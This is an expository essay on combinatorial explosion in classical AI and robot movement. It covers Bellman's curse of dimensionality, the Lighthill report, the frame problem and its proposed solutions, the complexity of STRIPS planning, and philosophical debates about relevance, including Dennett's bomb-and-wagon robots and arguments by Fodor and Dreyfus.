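# Combinatorial explosion in symbolic AI and robot movement, and the perception-action loop as a remedy

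## What is a combinatorial explosion?

A combinatorial explosion occurs when each element added to a problem multiplies the number of possibilities, so that checking them all soon becomes impossible. Such explosions occur throughout mathematics and computing, but they have a particular history in artificial intelligence. Symbolic AI, the dominant approach from the 1950s into the 1980s, stored descriptions of the world as sentences or similar structures and worked out what followed from them. Its programs did well on puzzles and table-top worlds but slowed badly as their builders added facts. Robot movement raises a similar problem, because each extra joint multiplies the number of postures from which a controller must choose. In 2012 Antoni Gomila and Vincent Müller proposed addressing both problems by letting the machine explore its surroundings and having that exploration organise it.

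### How fast the numbers grow

Suppose a machine has b choices at each step and needs a plan of d steps. Any first choice can be followed by any second choice, and so on, so there are bᵈ possible sequences. With ten choices and twenty steps, there are 10²⁰ sequences, and a computer that checks a billion per second would need about 3,200 years to check them all. Adding one step raises that to 32,000 years, so a computer ten times as fast could search only one step further in the same time.

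The number of combinations grows in the same way for facts and joints. A list of 100 yes-or-no facts (the door is open, the battery is charged) fits on a page, but the facts can combine in 2¹⁰⁰ ways, about 1.3 × 10³⁰. A body with 30 joints, each with ten possible settings, has 10³⁰ possible postures. The same computer would need thirty to forty trillion years to go through either set.

These calculations assume that the elements interact. The position of a robot's hand, for example, depends on all the joints of the arm at once, so their settings have to be judged together. If the best setting of each joint could be judged separately, 30 joints with ten settings each would require only 300 checks, and there would be no explosion. Much of the work on combinatorial explosion, in both logic and robotics, consists of looking for places where the elements interact less than they might.

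An explosion can also come from the method rather than the problem, so when one method explodes, another may still work. Bellman (1957), in *Multi-Dimensional Maximization and Dynamic Programming*, distinguished three things people mean by a solution: a proof that an answer exists, a procedure that would find it, and a procedure that finds it accurately enough in a reasonable time. His example of the second is Cramer's rule, a textbook formula for solving simultaneous linear equations that takes too long on large systems. For 100 equations, it requires determinants that each have 100! terms when written out in full, a number 158 digits long. Schoolbook elimination, which removes one unknown at a time, solves the same equations in roughly a third of a million multiplications.

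### Three things that can explode

In a combinatorial explosion, the quantity that grows may be the size of the description that somebody must write down or a machine must store, the amount of computation a machine needs for a search, or the number of trials it must make in the world.

A problem with a short description can require an enormous search. The rules of chess fit on a couple of pages, but the tree of possible games is too large for any computer to search in full. A designer can also avoid search by using a larger description. A policy is a rule that gives an action for each situation or sensor reading, and a robot with a complete policy only has to look up what to do. But a policy written as a plain table, with a row for every combination of 100 yes-or-no facts, has 2¹⁰⁰ rows.

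Trying postures on a physical robot takes far longer than evaluating them in a mathematical model. A robot with ten joints and ten settings for each has 10¹⁰ possible postures. A computer that evaluates a billion postures a second finishes in ten seconds. A robot that physically tries one posture a second needs 317 years, and its gears would wear out before then. Learning through trial spares the robot both the description and the search, but the number of trials it needs may be a bigger problem than either.

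### Bellman's curse of dimensionality

Bellman's own work shows that curbing the explosion caused by one of these quantities can leave the explosion caused by another. In the 1950s, at the RAND Corporation, he developed dynamic programming, a method for problems in which one decision leads to the next. For every state the system could be in, the method computes the best result obtainable from there, using the values already computed for the states one step further on, so it doesn't need to list whole sequences. With 10,000 states, ten actions and twenty steps, this takes about two million evaluations instead of 10²⁰, because the work no longer grows exponentially with the number of steps.

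The number of states is still a problem. If N quantities describe the system and each can take M values, there are Mᴺ states, and the method needs a stored value for every one. Bellman called this the "curse of dimensionality", where each of the N quantities is a dimension. Bellman and Dreyfus (1959), in *Functional Approximations and Dynamic Programming*, reported that on the computers of the day the procedure was extremely efficient with one variable and feasible with two, but ran out of fast memory with three or more.

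They avoided this by representing the whole function (the best obtainable result for each state) as a sum of standard polynomials and storing only the coefficients, instead of storing the function's value at every point. The table compares the storage needed for a grid of 100 values per variable with the storage needed for polynomials up to the fifth degree.

| Number of variables | Grid values to store | Coefficients to store |
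|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 6 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 21 |
| 3 | 1,000,000 | 56 |
| 4 | 100,000,000 | 126 |
| 5 | 10,000,000,000 | 252 |

With polynomials up to the tenth degree, five variables still need only 3,003 numbers. The machine must do more arithmetic, since it now calculates each value when it needs one. Bellman and Dreyfus accepted the extra arithmetic because the alternative was "additional memory capacity, which does not exist".

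The saving also depends on the best result changing smoothly from one state to the next. A handful of smooth curves will get it wrong where it jumps, as it does when a foot either clears a step or catches on it. The evidence in the paper is also thinner than the table suggests, because the one numerical test that Bellman and Dreyfus printed had a single variable, where the grid was never a problem. In that test, the two methods agreed to within about 0.015 on values from zero to nearly nine. Still, the idea of replacing a huge table with a compact formula has lasted, and neural networks now do the same job in robot learning.

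Better hardware has made room for only a few more variables. A good workstation today can hold 10¹⁰ numbers, enough to store one for each combination of five variables with 100 values each, whereas Bellman could handle two such variables.

### The Lighthill report

The phrase "combinatorial explosion" became notorious in AI through the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). Britain's Science Research Council was receiving a growing number of grant applications and asked James Lighthill for an outsider's opinion of the field. Lighthill held the Lucasian chair of applied mathematics at Cambridge and was known for his work on fluids. He spent two months reading and talking to researchers. His survey, dated July 1972, opens the report, and comments from other scientists follow it.

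Lighthill found disappointment nearly everywhere, and as a mathematician he blamed one general cause: "failure to recognise the implications of the combinatorial explosion". A program with a large store of knowledge has to combine items from the store according to rules, and the number of possible groupings grows explosively as the store does. By his account, logicians had supplied procedures for proving theorems by machine, but the explosion had cancelled the benefit of each increase in computer power. Programs that learned to recognise spoken words from many speakers seemed feasible, he thought, only for tiny vocabularies such as the ten digits. The work he admired most was Terry Winograd's program for conversing in English about blocks on a table. Even that needed a large computer to converse slowly about one small world, and Lighthill expected the explosion to prevent conversation about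 any much wider world.

*The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) restates his complaint in terms of the bᵈ positions that lie d steps down a search tree. This is a fair description of the problem in theorem provers, though his own definition concerned the size of the knowledge store more than the length of the plan.

Lighthill credited AI's successes to heuristics, by which he meant programs filled with human experience of the problem at hand. Because the intelligence then came from people, he counted this as a setback for AI's larger ambitions. John McCarthy, one of the founders of the field, objected in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"* that AI researchers had known about the explosion from the beginning, and that "heuristic" ordinarily just meant "a device for reducing this explosion". He conceded that some people had briefly expected too much of general-purpose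 heuristics in theorem proving.

Arithmetic shows why both men were partly right. If a rule of thumb eliminates seven of the ten choices at each step of the twenty-step plan, 3²⁰ sequences remain, about 3.5 billion, and the computer that needed 3,200 years finishes in under four seconds. But the number of sequences still grows exponentially, so a forty-step plan takes nearly 400 years to search even with the rule. The rule may also have eliminated the right move at any step. McCarthy reported a similar problem in chess programs, whose mistakes usually came from not examining a line of play and less often from misjudging a final position.

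Chess also shows that a combinatorial explosion can prevent a program from checking every possible game without preventing it from playing well. Lighthill noted that masters easily beat the best programs of the time. IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world champion in 1997, even though the tree of possible games was exactly as big as it had been in 1972.

The Lighthill report nevertheless damaged AI research in Britain. According to the overview that now accompanies it, British academics and their funders lost confidence in AI for almost a decade. Lighthill was especially pessimistic about robots, but he blamed the computer time needed to tell objects apart and the engineering complications of coordinating eye and hand. He did not treat the choice of a movement as a combinatorial explosion in its own right.

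### One remedy for two explosions

A degree of freedom is one independent way in which a body can move. An elbow hinge has one, while a shoulder has three because it can swing forward, swing sideways and twist. The perception-action loop is the cycle in which sensing guides action and action changes what the machine senses next. People do this too: when you turn your head to see a cup better, the new view guides your hand. Active exploration means acting in order to learn how the world, or one's own body, responds. A baby explores when it waves an arm about and watches it, and so does a robot that sends small commands to its motors and records what happens. Every exploring machine is in a perception-action loop, but some machines in such a loop don't explore, such as a thermostat, which senses and acts without learning anything.

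Gomila and Müller wrote *Challenges for Artificial Cognitive Systems* (2012) for EuCogII, a European research network, after three workshops on what would count as progress in the field. They defined a cognitive system as one that learns from individual experience and uses what it has learned flexibly to achieve its own goals. They thought combinatorial explosion was the main obstacle to this flexibility, whatever approach a researcher took.

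Gomila and Müller discuss the remedy in a passage on learning. Classical AI has the frame problem, which in its original form is the problem of stating in logic what an action changes without listing everything it leaves alone. Robots and animals have Bernstein's problem, named after the Soviet physiologist Nikolai Bernstein, which Gomila and Müller describe as finding the optimal way to move the body, given a goal. They present the frame problem as a combinatorial explosion and add that the degrees of freedom of a moving body could cause another. The "more promising way" to block both, they write, is "getting the system configured via its active exploration of the environment", which they gloss as "the perception-action loop". They call this a requirement on a system's architecture more than a scale for measuring progress, and suggest that the system may even have to be built up through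 interaction with its environment.

That is nearly the whole argument, made in a few sentences with no derivation or experiment. Gomila and Müller were writing an overview of the field, though, and say that they kept references to a minimum. For the part about movement, they cite one paper, by Fumiya Iida, Gabriel Gómez and Rolf Pfeifer (2005), on a running four-legged robot in Zurich. The citation is an odd fit for the remedy. In related work, Iida and Pfeifer attribute the success of very simple controllers to the way a body's materials and mechanics interact with the ground. This supports good body design, but a robot could have a well-designed body without ever exploring anything.

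Later in the same paper exploration has competition. Gomila and Müller list several ways of containing the explosion and do not rank them:

- Heuristics, in the sense of quick and fallible rules suited to a context, avoid exhaustive calculation, but something has to decide which rule takes charge.
- Dynamic fields are models in which activation spreads over a continuous map of options until one wins, so that control needs no central executive.
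- Use of the body and its sensorimotor loops might constrain the options both in representation and in movement.
- Emotion could serve as a quick evaluation of a situation from simple cues, in place of a full calculation of expected benefit.

They also mention simpler control requirements, and genetic algorithms, which vary a controller at random and keep the versions that do better. They fault genetic algorithms because the individual machine learns nothing. They say that different programmes may turn out to be compatible, and they ask for new ideas. Next to this list, the confident sentence about exploration looks like a judgement about where to put one's effort, made by people who knew the question was open.

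The claim can still be tested, starting with the supposed parallel between the frame problem and the explosion in the joints. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* notes that, in the plainest logical notation, the number of statements about what stays the same grows as the number of actions times the number of facts. A hundred of each gives 10,000 statements, which are tedious to write but far fewer than 2¹⁰⁰. Logicians have largely solved this narrow problem, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Frame Problem*, and philosophers now debate a wider one. Which frame problem is exploration supposed to block, and is it the same kind of explosion as the one in the joints? Does exploring reduce the possibilities a robot must deal with, or does the robot still have to work through them by trial? How much do the body and the designer narrow the possibilities before exploring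 begins? Could a robot get the same benefit with less effort from a human demonstration or a simulator?

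## Why must a logical reasoner say what an action leaves unchanged?

In logic, a conclusion follows only if it is true in every case that the premises allow. A program that reasons this way cannot conclude that white walls are still white after it opens a door, unless its premises rule out that opening the door changes their colour. McCarthy and Hayes (1969) met this difficulty in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, while designing a program that would carry out a plan only after proving that it would work, and they called it the frame problem.

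### The situation calculus

McCarthy and Hayes wrote their proofs in the situation calculus, a notation for describing a changing world in logic. A situation is the state of the whole world at one moment. A fluent is anything that can differ from one situation to the next, such as a block's colour or whether it is raining. An action leads from one situation to another, and later authors write do(a, s) for the situation that results from doing action a in situation s. Nobody could describe a whole situation, so the program starts with a few sentences about it and derives others from them.

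The problem arose in McCarthy and Hayes's example of a telephone call, in which a program has to prove that if one person looks up another's number and dials it, the two will end up in conversation. The premises were that the caller has a phone book and a telephone, that the other person is listed and at home, and that dialling the number of someone at home leads to a conversation. The proof failed despite these premises because nothing guaranteed that, after the caller looked up the number, the caller would still have the telephone and the other person would still be at home. McCarthy and Hayes added both guarantees to the premise about looking up numbers, and admitted that these additions were "quite ad hoc".

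The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a smaller example, with one rule for painting and one for moving:

- After Paint(x, c), object x has colour c.
- After Move(x, p), object x is at position p.

Suppose object A is red and in the house, and the program paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. The painting rule implies that A is blue after the first action, and the moving rule implies that A is in the garden after the second. But it doesn't follow that A ends up blue, because neither rule connects an object's colour after a move with its colour before. Both rules would still be true in a world where moving an object turned it green.

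The obvious repair is to add two frame axioms, which are statements of what an action leaves alone:

- After Move(x, p), object x has whatever colour it had before.
- After Paint(x, c), object x is wherever it was before.

With these, the program can prove that A is blue and in the garden.

### How many frame axioms?

Each action needs a frame axiom for every property it doesn't change. With 10 actions and 100 properties, and each action changing two properties, that makes 10 × 98 = 980 frame axioms. *Actions* (Brachman and Levesque, 2005) gives roughly double, because a yes-or-no property needs one axiom for staying true and another for staying false. It is also easy to forget one. The list in *Actions* of things that don't affect an object's colour includes opening a door, using the phone and electing a new Prime Minister of Canada.

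But the 980 comes from multiplying actions by properties, just as the 10,000 statements came from multiplying a hundred actions by a hundred facts, so this is not a combinatorial explosion. Doubling both the actions and the properties raises the total to 3,960 frame axioms, about four times as many. Even 1,000 actions and 10,000 properties would need only about ten million. Writing those by hand would be impractical, but a computer could generate them from a list of what each action changes, and a phone could store them.

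Gomila and Müller's description of the frame problem as a combinatorial explosion is therefore wrong for the problem McCarthy and Hayes posed. The exponential growth in computation in logical AI comes from searching for a plan, and it remains even without the frame axioms.

### Leaving unmentioned facts alone

Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson avoided frame axioms in STRIPS, a planner they built at the Stanford Research Institute and described in 1971. STRIPS keeps a list of facts that are currently true. Each action has preconditions that must hold before it can happen, facts to delete from the list, and facts to add. Painting A blue deletes Colour(A, Red) and adds Colour(A, Blue). Moving A to the garden deletes Position(A, House), adds Position(A, Garden) and leaves Colour(A, Blue) on the list.

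Drew McDermott, an AI researcher at Yale, later called this the "sleeping dog" strategy, after the proverb "let sleeping dogs lie." McCarthy and Hayes had suggested a similar approach in their original paper, in which a designer would name the fluents that an action changes and presume the rest unchanged.

The strategy works well if the list is complete. In the plain form of STRIPS, any fact missing from the list counts as false, so a robot can't record that it doesn't know whether there is a cup in the cupboard. Thielscher (1999) argues in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus* that the frame problem becomes a fundamental challenge when an agent has to act on partial information, as intelligent agents mostly do.

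### The Yale shooting problem

Logicians wanted a general rule that would also work with partial information. The rule was to assume that an action leaves a fact unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary. Classical logic can't express this rule, because in classical logic a new premise never cancels a conclusion, and here it sometimes should. For example, someone who has concluded that A kept its colour should withdraw that conclusion on learning that A landed in a pot of paint during the move.

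McCarthy's answer was circumscription, which assumes that as few things as possible are abnormal. He wrote a single axiom under which every fact persists through every action unless that fact is abnormal with respect to that action. Many models, or ways the world might be, satisfy this axiom, including absurd ones with abnormalities everywhere. Circumscription keeps only the minimal models, those in which no abnormality can be removed without contradicting the premises. Lifschitz's *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default* recounts that McCarthy tried this on blocks that a program can move and paint. He hoped that every minimal model would have the right colours and positions, but some did not.

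Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, found a much simpler failure, which became known as the Yale shooting problem. A person is alive. Somebody loads a gun, waits, and then shoots the person. The premises are that loading makes the gun loaded, that a shot from a loaded gun kills, and that facts persist unless they are abnormal. The person should be dead at the end, but there are two minimal models:

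| | After loading | After waiting | After shooting | The one abnormality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected model | Alive, gun loaded | Alive, gun loaded | Dead | Life does not persist through the shot |
| Unexpected model | Alive, gun loaded | Alive, gun unloaded | Alive | The loading does not persist through the wait |

In the unexpected model, the gun becomes unloaded during the wait. This is an abnormality, but it prevents another, the person's death. Each model has a single abnormality that the other lacks, so circumscription rules out neither. The program can conclude only what is true in both models, so it can't conclude that the person dies.

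People see at once which model is right because they follow the story forwards and expect the gun to stay loaded until something unloads it. This simple form of circumscription instead compares whole histories, and it treats a change without a cause as no worse than a change with one.

Hanks and McDermott argued that other non-monotonic logics (logics in which a new premise can cancel an old conclusion) failed in the same way, including one devised by Raymond Reiter, a logician at the University of Toronto. Their argument was less decisive than it seemed because, as Lifschitz points out, they had translated McCarthy's abnormalities into Reiter's logic and had not tested the rule Reiter himself had proposed for the frame problem in 1980.

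### Reiter's successor state axioms

In 1991 Reiter published a solution that needs only classical logic. The designer writes one axiom for each fluent, called a successor state axiom, covering everything that can change it. All of these axioms have the same pattern: a fluent is true after an action if and only if the action made it true, or it was true already and the action didn't make it false. For colour in the paint-and-move example, the axiom is:

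Colour(x, c, do(a, s)) ↔ a = Paint(x, c) ∨ [Colour(x, c, s) ∧ ¬∃c′ (a = Paint(x, c′) ∧ c′ ≠ c)]

In words, x has colour c after action a exactly when a was painting x colour c, or x already had colour c and a was not painting it a different colour.

Now let the action be Move(A, Garden). This isn't a painting action, so the part before the "or" is false and the exception at the end doesn't apply. By the axiom, A is then blue after the move if and only if it was blue before. It was, so it is still blue. The proof uses no separate axiom about what moving does to colour, because the colour axiom holds for any action a, but it does need a premise that Move and Paint are different actions. If a designer adds forty more actions, the colour axiom needs changing only if one of them changes an object's colour.

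By Soutchanski's count, this method needs one axiom for each fluent and one for each action's preconditions. That makes 110 axioms for 10 actions and 100 fluents, not counting the premises that keep differently named actions distinct. The axioms for fluents are not especially long, because each grows with the number of actions that affect its fluent, and the 100 in this example cover only 20 effects in total.

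The saving depends on the assumption that the designer has listed every cause of every change. In Reiter's derivation, this assumption produces statements such as "if an object has changed colour, somebody painted it", which Brachman and Levesque describe as frame axioms in disguise. If the designer forgets that sunlight fades paint, the program will prove that a fence painted blue ten years ago is still the same blue.

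Thielscher adds that writing down what stays the same is a separate task from computing it, and that Reiter's axioms deal only with the writing. In his example, a nephew murders his aunt by pouring poisoned milk into her tea. To prove that she dies when she drinks it, a program must first prove that she was still alive after the nephew mixed in the milk. It has to carry each fact it needs across each action in this way, one inference at a time. For 100 known facts and a plan of 20 actions, that takes 2,000 inferences. Thielscher's own notation treats the whole state as a single object and updates it all at once, even when parts of it are unknown. This saves work, though the number of separate inferences grows only as the number of facts times the number of actions, not exponentially.

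### Indirect effects and endless exceptions

The ramification problem, one of two related problems that have proved harder to handle, concerns the indirect effects of actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a robot that takes a cup out of a cupboard and updates the cup's location. If there was a spoon in the cup, the spoon has moved too, although the robot did not act on it directly. Under the sleeping dog strategy, the robot's list would still show the spoon in the cupboard.

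The designer can add a rule that the contents of a container move with it. Reiter's method doesn't handle such rules easily, because the designer must work out the indirect effects beforehand and write them in as direct ones. Lifschitz explains that this is why the developers of the RCS Advisor instead chose the rule Reiter had proposed in 1980. The RCS Advisor checked whether the Space Shuttle could still manoeuvre in orbit after several parts of its control system had failed. Flipping a switch directly changed only the switch, and the program derived the indirect effects from rules about the wiring and plumbing.

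Reiter's 1980 rule, the frame default, lets a program conclude that a fact still holds after an action if it held before and if assuming so contradicts nothing else. For years, no software existed to test the rule. In 1987, researchers noticed that Prolog, a programming language already in wide use, handled negation in much the same way as Reiter's logic handled defaults. Faster programs called answer set solvers followed, and by 2001 the RCS Advisor used the frame default.

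The qualification problem concerns the conditions under which an action works. McCarthy and Hayes listed ways the telephone call could go wrong: the page might be missing from the phone book, the caller might be blind, or the phone system might be out of order. They could have kept adding to the list, so they proposed saying only that a call "normally" leads to a conversation. A blunter remedy, from Soutchanski's course, is to ignore the minor qualifications and assume that the designer has written down every precondition that matters.

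Murray Shanahan, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry, regards the technical problem as largely solved because several existing methods are good enough for logic-based AI. A complete solution, however, has to handle simultaneous actions, uncertain outcomes, continuous change and indirect effects. Lifschitz gives more practical evidence, noting that the frame default now runs in efficient software and that engineers have used it on a real spacecraft. Soutchanski is more guarded, saying that Reiter's 1991 method solves the problem "sometimes", for simple actions that happen one at a time and have definite results.

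These judgements seem right for a machine whose parts and possible changes an engineer can list. They don't explain how a robot in an ordinary kitchen could tell which of its many beliefs to reconsider after picking up a cup. This question of relevance is the wider frame problem that philosophers discuss.

### Why planning is still hard

STRIPS has no frame axioms, so it shows how much difficulty remains without them. *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (Bylander, 1994) studies the simplest version of the task, in which the planner has a complete description of the starting state and the result of every action is certain. In a world of b blocks on a table, there are b² + b possible facts and b³ − b² possible moves. The accompanying table compares these numbers with the number of ways to arrange the blocks.

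| Blocks | Possible facts | Possible moves | Arrangements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | 18 | 13 |
| 10 | 110 | 900 | about 59 million |
| 20 | 420 | 7,600 | about 3 × 10²⁰ |

The description of 20 blocks would fit in a small file, but no computer could go through all the arrangements.

Bylander proved that deciding whether a STRIPS problem has any solution is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, however long it takes. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in that class, and a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in the class. Nobody knows of such a method, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

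The first half of Bylander's proof shows that a planner needs only modest memory to work out whether it can get from one state to another within N steps. It can if it can reach some halfway state in half the steps, and the goal from there in the other half. The planner tries every possible halfway state in turn and splits each half again in the same way, reusing its memory as it goes. With 100 yes-or-no facts, it never needs more than about 100 levels of splitting, so a few kilobytes are enough to store the states it is working on. However, trying every halfway state at every level takes far too long to be practical.

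Bylander shows that no problem in PSPACE is harder than STRIPS planning by translating computations into planning problems. For any computation that runs in a modest amount of memory, he writes a set of STRIPS actions that imitate it step by step, so that a plan exists exactly when the computation accepts its input. A planner that was fast on every problem could therefore be used to predict the outcome of any such computation quickly. Each action has at most two preconditions and two effects, so keeping actions simple doesn't help much.

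Sometimes the plan itself is enormous. Imagine 30 switches, all off, that work like the digits of a binary counter. A switch can be turned on only when every switch to its right is on, and turning it on turns those switches off again. Turning on all 30 takes 2³⁰ − 1 steps, more than a billion, even though there are only 30 actions. Bylander shows that this is close to the limit, since the shortest plan with n conditions has fewer than 2ⁿ steps. A longer plan would return to an earlier state, so it could be shortened by skipping the loop.

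A PSPACE-complete problem can have many easy cases, and planning how to stack blocks is one of them. A robot can put every block on the table and then build the towers it wants from the bottom up, which takes at most two moves per block. Twenty blocks have 3 × 10²⁰ possible arrangements, but this method needs no more than 40 moves and no search. A robot that can accept a few wasted moves therefore avoids the combinatorial explosion, but finding the *shortest* plan is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems for which no known method stays fast on every large case.

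### How planners avoid most of the search

Many modern planners search with a heuristic, an estimate of how far each state is from the goal, and look first at the states that seem closest. They often get this estimate by solving an easier problem in which actions never make a fact false. Once a block is clear it stays clear, and a robot that moves to the next room is still in the first one too. Bylander found that if, in addition, no action requires a fact to be false, a computer can quickly tell whether a plan exists. Finding the shortest plan is still hard, so planners find a reasonably short one and use its length as the estimate.

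Bylander's example of a STRIPS problem shows how this helps. Block C sits on block A, block B stands beside them, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. There are three possible first moves. Putting B on C achieves half the goal at once but leaves A under two blocks. If the planner ignores deletions, it estimates that at least three more moves are needed after putting B on C or C on B, but only two after putting C on the table. A planner that follows the lowest estimate therefore puts C on the table, then B on C, then A on B.

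The same shortcut fails when a problem is hard because of what its actions use up or undo. For the 30 switches, the estimate is 30 moves, because in the easier problem a switch that has gone on never goes off again. The real plan takes more than a billion moves. Similarly, if the estimate for a delivery van ignores the fuel that driving uses, all 3,628,800 orders of visiting ten customers look feasible. When the tank is large enough for only a few of those routes, the planner may have to follow a great many others until the fuel runs out.

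So a heuristic saves time when its estimate is a good guide, but nothing guarantees this for a general-purpose planner. Bylander called his results "not encouraging" for planners meant to work in any domain, and expected researchers to turn to special methods for special kinds of problem. He also noted that a worst-case proof doesn't rule out that most planning problems could be easy under some assumptions about which ones come up.

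STRIPS planning in Bylander's form also needs a finite list of facts and actions before the search begins. Soutchanski's 2025 course leaves two harder kinds of planning until after the basics. In one, not all the objects are named in advance. In the other, an action includes a quantity that can vary continuously, such as the angle in a command to bend a robot's elbow, which can take any value within the joint's range.

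## How can a machine find what is relevant without checking everything?

A planner with a short list of facts can check them all after every action, but a robot that knew as much about the world as a person does would need a way to find the few facts that matter. Finding them is the wider frame problem, which some philosophers call the relevance problem.

### Dennett's three robots

The philosopher Daniel Dennett introduced the problem with a story in *Cognitive Wheels* (1984). A robot called R1 learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out of the room. The bomb is on the wagon too. R1 has this fact in its memory but doesn't work out that moving the wagon will also move the bomb, and the bomb goes off.

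The designers then build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of an action before acting. It proves that pulling out the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. The bomb explodes as it starts to prove that the wheels will make more turns than the wagon has wheels. Their last robot, R2D1, can label consequences as relevant or irrelevant. It sits outside the room adding thousands of irrelevant consequences to a list of things to ignore, until it too runs out of time.

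R1 overlooks the bomb just as the sleeping dog strategy overlooked the spoon in the cup. R1D1 tries to avoid this by deducing everything, but there is always something more to deduce. Labelling consequences, as R2D1 does, saves no work if the robot has to derive each one first. Marvin Minsky, who headed the AI laboratory at MIT, had explained that this work is hard to avoid because new premises never cancel old conclusions in classical logic. Axioms about relevance would therefore leave all the unwanted theorems in place and add "annoying statements about their irrelevancy".

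Dennett concluded that a robot needs a design that "genuinely ignores most of what it knows". More accurate knowledge wouldn't be enough. He imagined a robot, R1D1, with perfect probabilities for all the effects it could detect, including a 99.7% chance that the bomb stays on the moving wagon. The robot would still have to find that probability among all the others.

A computer that checks a billion items per second would get through a million facts, one at a time, in a thousandth of a second. But R1 needed to combine two facts, that the bomb was on the wagon and that the wagon was leaving the room. A million facts form about 500 billion pairs, which would take the computer eight minutes to check. Sets of three would take five years, and sets of four more than a million years. Gomila and Müller's term "combinatorial explosion", which was wrong for frame axioms, is therefore fair here if a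 robot really has to try the combinations.

### Fodor's argument that anything may matter

Shanahan's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates two forms of the problem. The epistemological problem is how sentence-like representations could capture relevance at all, given that it depends on context and has no fixed limits. The computational problem is how a program could limit its reasoning to what is relevant without going through everything else. Suppose a robot takes a cup out of a cupboard. If it is making tea, it matters that the cup can now be filled, but if it is cleaning the cupboard, it matters that the shelf under the cup is now bare. Because the relevant consequences of the same action depend on the task, a designer can't simply attach a list of them to the action.

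Jerry Fodor, a philosopher of mind, argued that better lists would not solve the problem. He compared everyday belief with science, where evidence for a theory can come from anywhere. Geologists' estimates of the age of the Earth, for instance, turned out to depend on radioactivity. Reasoning by analogy relies on information from areas that had seemed irrelevant. If anything a person knows may bear on a belief, nobody can decide in advance which facts to consult.

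Fodor thought that computation could explain processes that use limited information, such as early vision. But he argued that a mind that worked by computation would have to search everything it believed just to decide whether to take an umbrella when it was cloudy. *Applying global workspace theory to the frame problem* (Shanahan and Baars, 2005) quotes him calling this "vastly too large a space to have to search". He concluded that it was a mystery what model of the mind cognitive science should try next.

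Fodor also questioned the assumption that most facts survive most actions. He defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his fridge is switched on, so that switching the fridge off changes a fact about every particle in the universe. Shanahan replies that one can state this effect concisely in logic. But the example shows that the assumption holds only for a sensible choice of properties. In a logical AI program, a person has made that choice before the program starts.

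### Dreyfus's regress of contexts

Minsky proposed that a machine store "frames" (unrelated to frame axioms), which describe what normally matters in typical situations such as a birthday party. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus objected that a robot would first have to recognise that it was at a birthday party. To do so, it would need another frame to tell it which features of the scene to use, and yet another to select that one. In *Why Heideggerian AI Failed* (2007), Dreyfus calls this a "regress of frames for recognizing relevant frames for recognizing relevant facts".

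He gave a more detailed example in an earlier book. To see two dots in a picture as eyes, a program must already have recognised a face. To recognise the face, it must separate the shape and hair from the shadows and highlights. It can do that only in a wider context, such as a domestic scene, where faces are to be expected. To recognise that scene, it must attend to the people rather than the clouds. If the program recognises each context by its relevant features, but needs a wider context to tell which features are relevant, it can never start.

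The regress would stop if a program could recognise something without first judging what was relevant. A camera's face detector finds a face without deciding whether the scene is domestic, because it was trained to recognise the whole pattern. Dreyfus's argument is strong against the programs he was targeting, which apply one explicit rule after another, but weaker against learned pattern recognition. However, the detector only detects the face, and whether the face matters still depends on what the machine is trying to do.

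The record of early AI also supported Dreyfus. Programmers in the 1960s and early 1970s worked in "micro-worlds", where they decided beforehand which few features could be relevant, and in his view no one had successfully extended these to common sense. Dennett was somewhat less critical of stored stereotypes, granting that programs using them often behaved quite naturally while events followed the expected pattern. When events didn't, he said, the programs blundered on like insects following an instinct.

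### Do people solve the problem?

People overlook consequences too. Dennett mentions projects like moving a piano, where people plan the whole operation and still meet an obstacle they could have foreseen. According to the theory of bounded rationality, which goes back to the economist Herbert Simon, people reason with limited time and memory and settle for an answer that is good enough. Fodor called the frame problem "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking". A robot that doesn't need certainty can stop when its time runs out, which addresses part of his worry.

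The robot must still choose what to think about before then, because stopping in time was not enough for R1. Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, argues that mental shortcuts face a dilemma. If a robot chooses its shortcuts to suit the context, it must first recognise the context. If it uses the same ones everywhere, there is no reason to expect them to separate relevant facts from irrelevant ones. Evolution or training could supply a reason by weeding out shortcuts that did badly, but only for the kinds of situation in which they were tested.

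Dennett suggests that people make up for "sloppy planning powers" partly by checking their progress as they go. R1 could have done this by looking back at the wagon and seeing the bomb. One glance would have replaced a long deduction, which is much of the appeal of the perception-action loop. But R1 would still have had to recognize that the bomb, out of everything in view, was a reason to let go of the wagon.

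### Indexes and parallel specialists

Shanahan and Baars point out that searching a large store takes little computation if the store is well organised. In a balanced tree of sorted items, each comparison rules out about half of what remains, so finding one item among a billion takes about 30 comparisons. Fodor was therefore wrong to infer that because anything might be relevant, a mind must search everything.

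An index might even have saved R1, because looking up "wagon" would have returned the fact that the bomb was on it, along with the wagon's colour and number of wheels. But if the bomb had been in a box on the wagon, R1 would have needed to look up the box as well. With 20 facts filed under each object, following every link three steps leads to 8,000 facts, and six steps to 64 million. Shanahan notes in his encyclopedia entry that a search engine instantly finds pages that mention both bananas and mandolins, but only after somebody has thought to ask for both.

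Shanahan and Baars call the design of Dennett's robot "absurd" because a single process goes through a long list one item at a time. They propose an alternative based on Baars's global workspace theory, in which many specialist processes run at once and compete for access to a shared workspace. The workspace broadcasts the winner's information to all the specialists, and some of them respond to it. For example, when a person sees an elephant in an inkblot, a specialist that constantly checks for elephant shapes detects one and competes for access to the workspace. No central process has to try a face, then a butterfly and so on.

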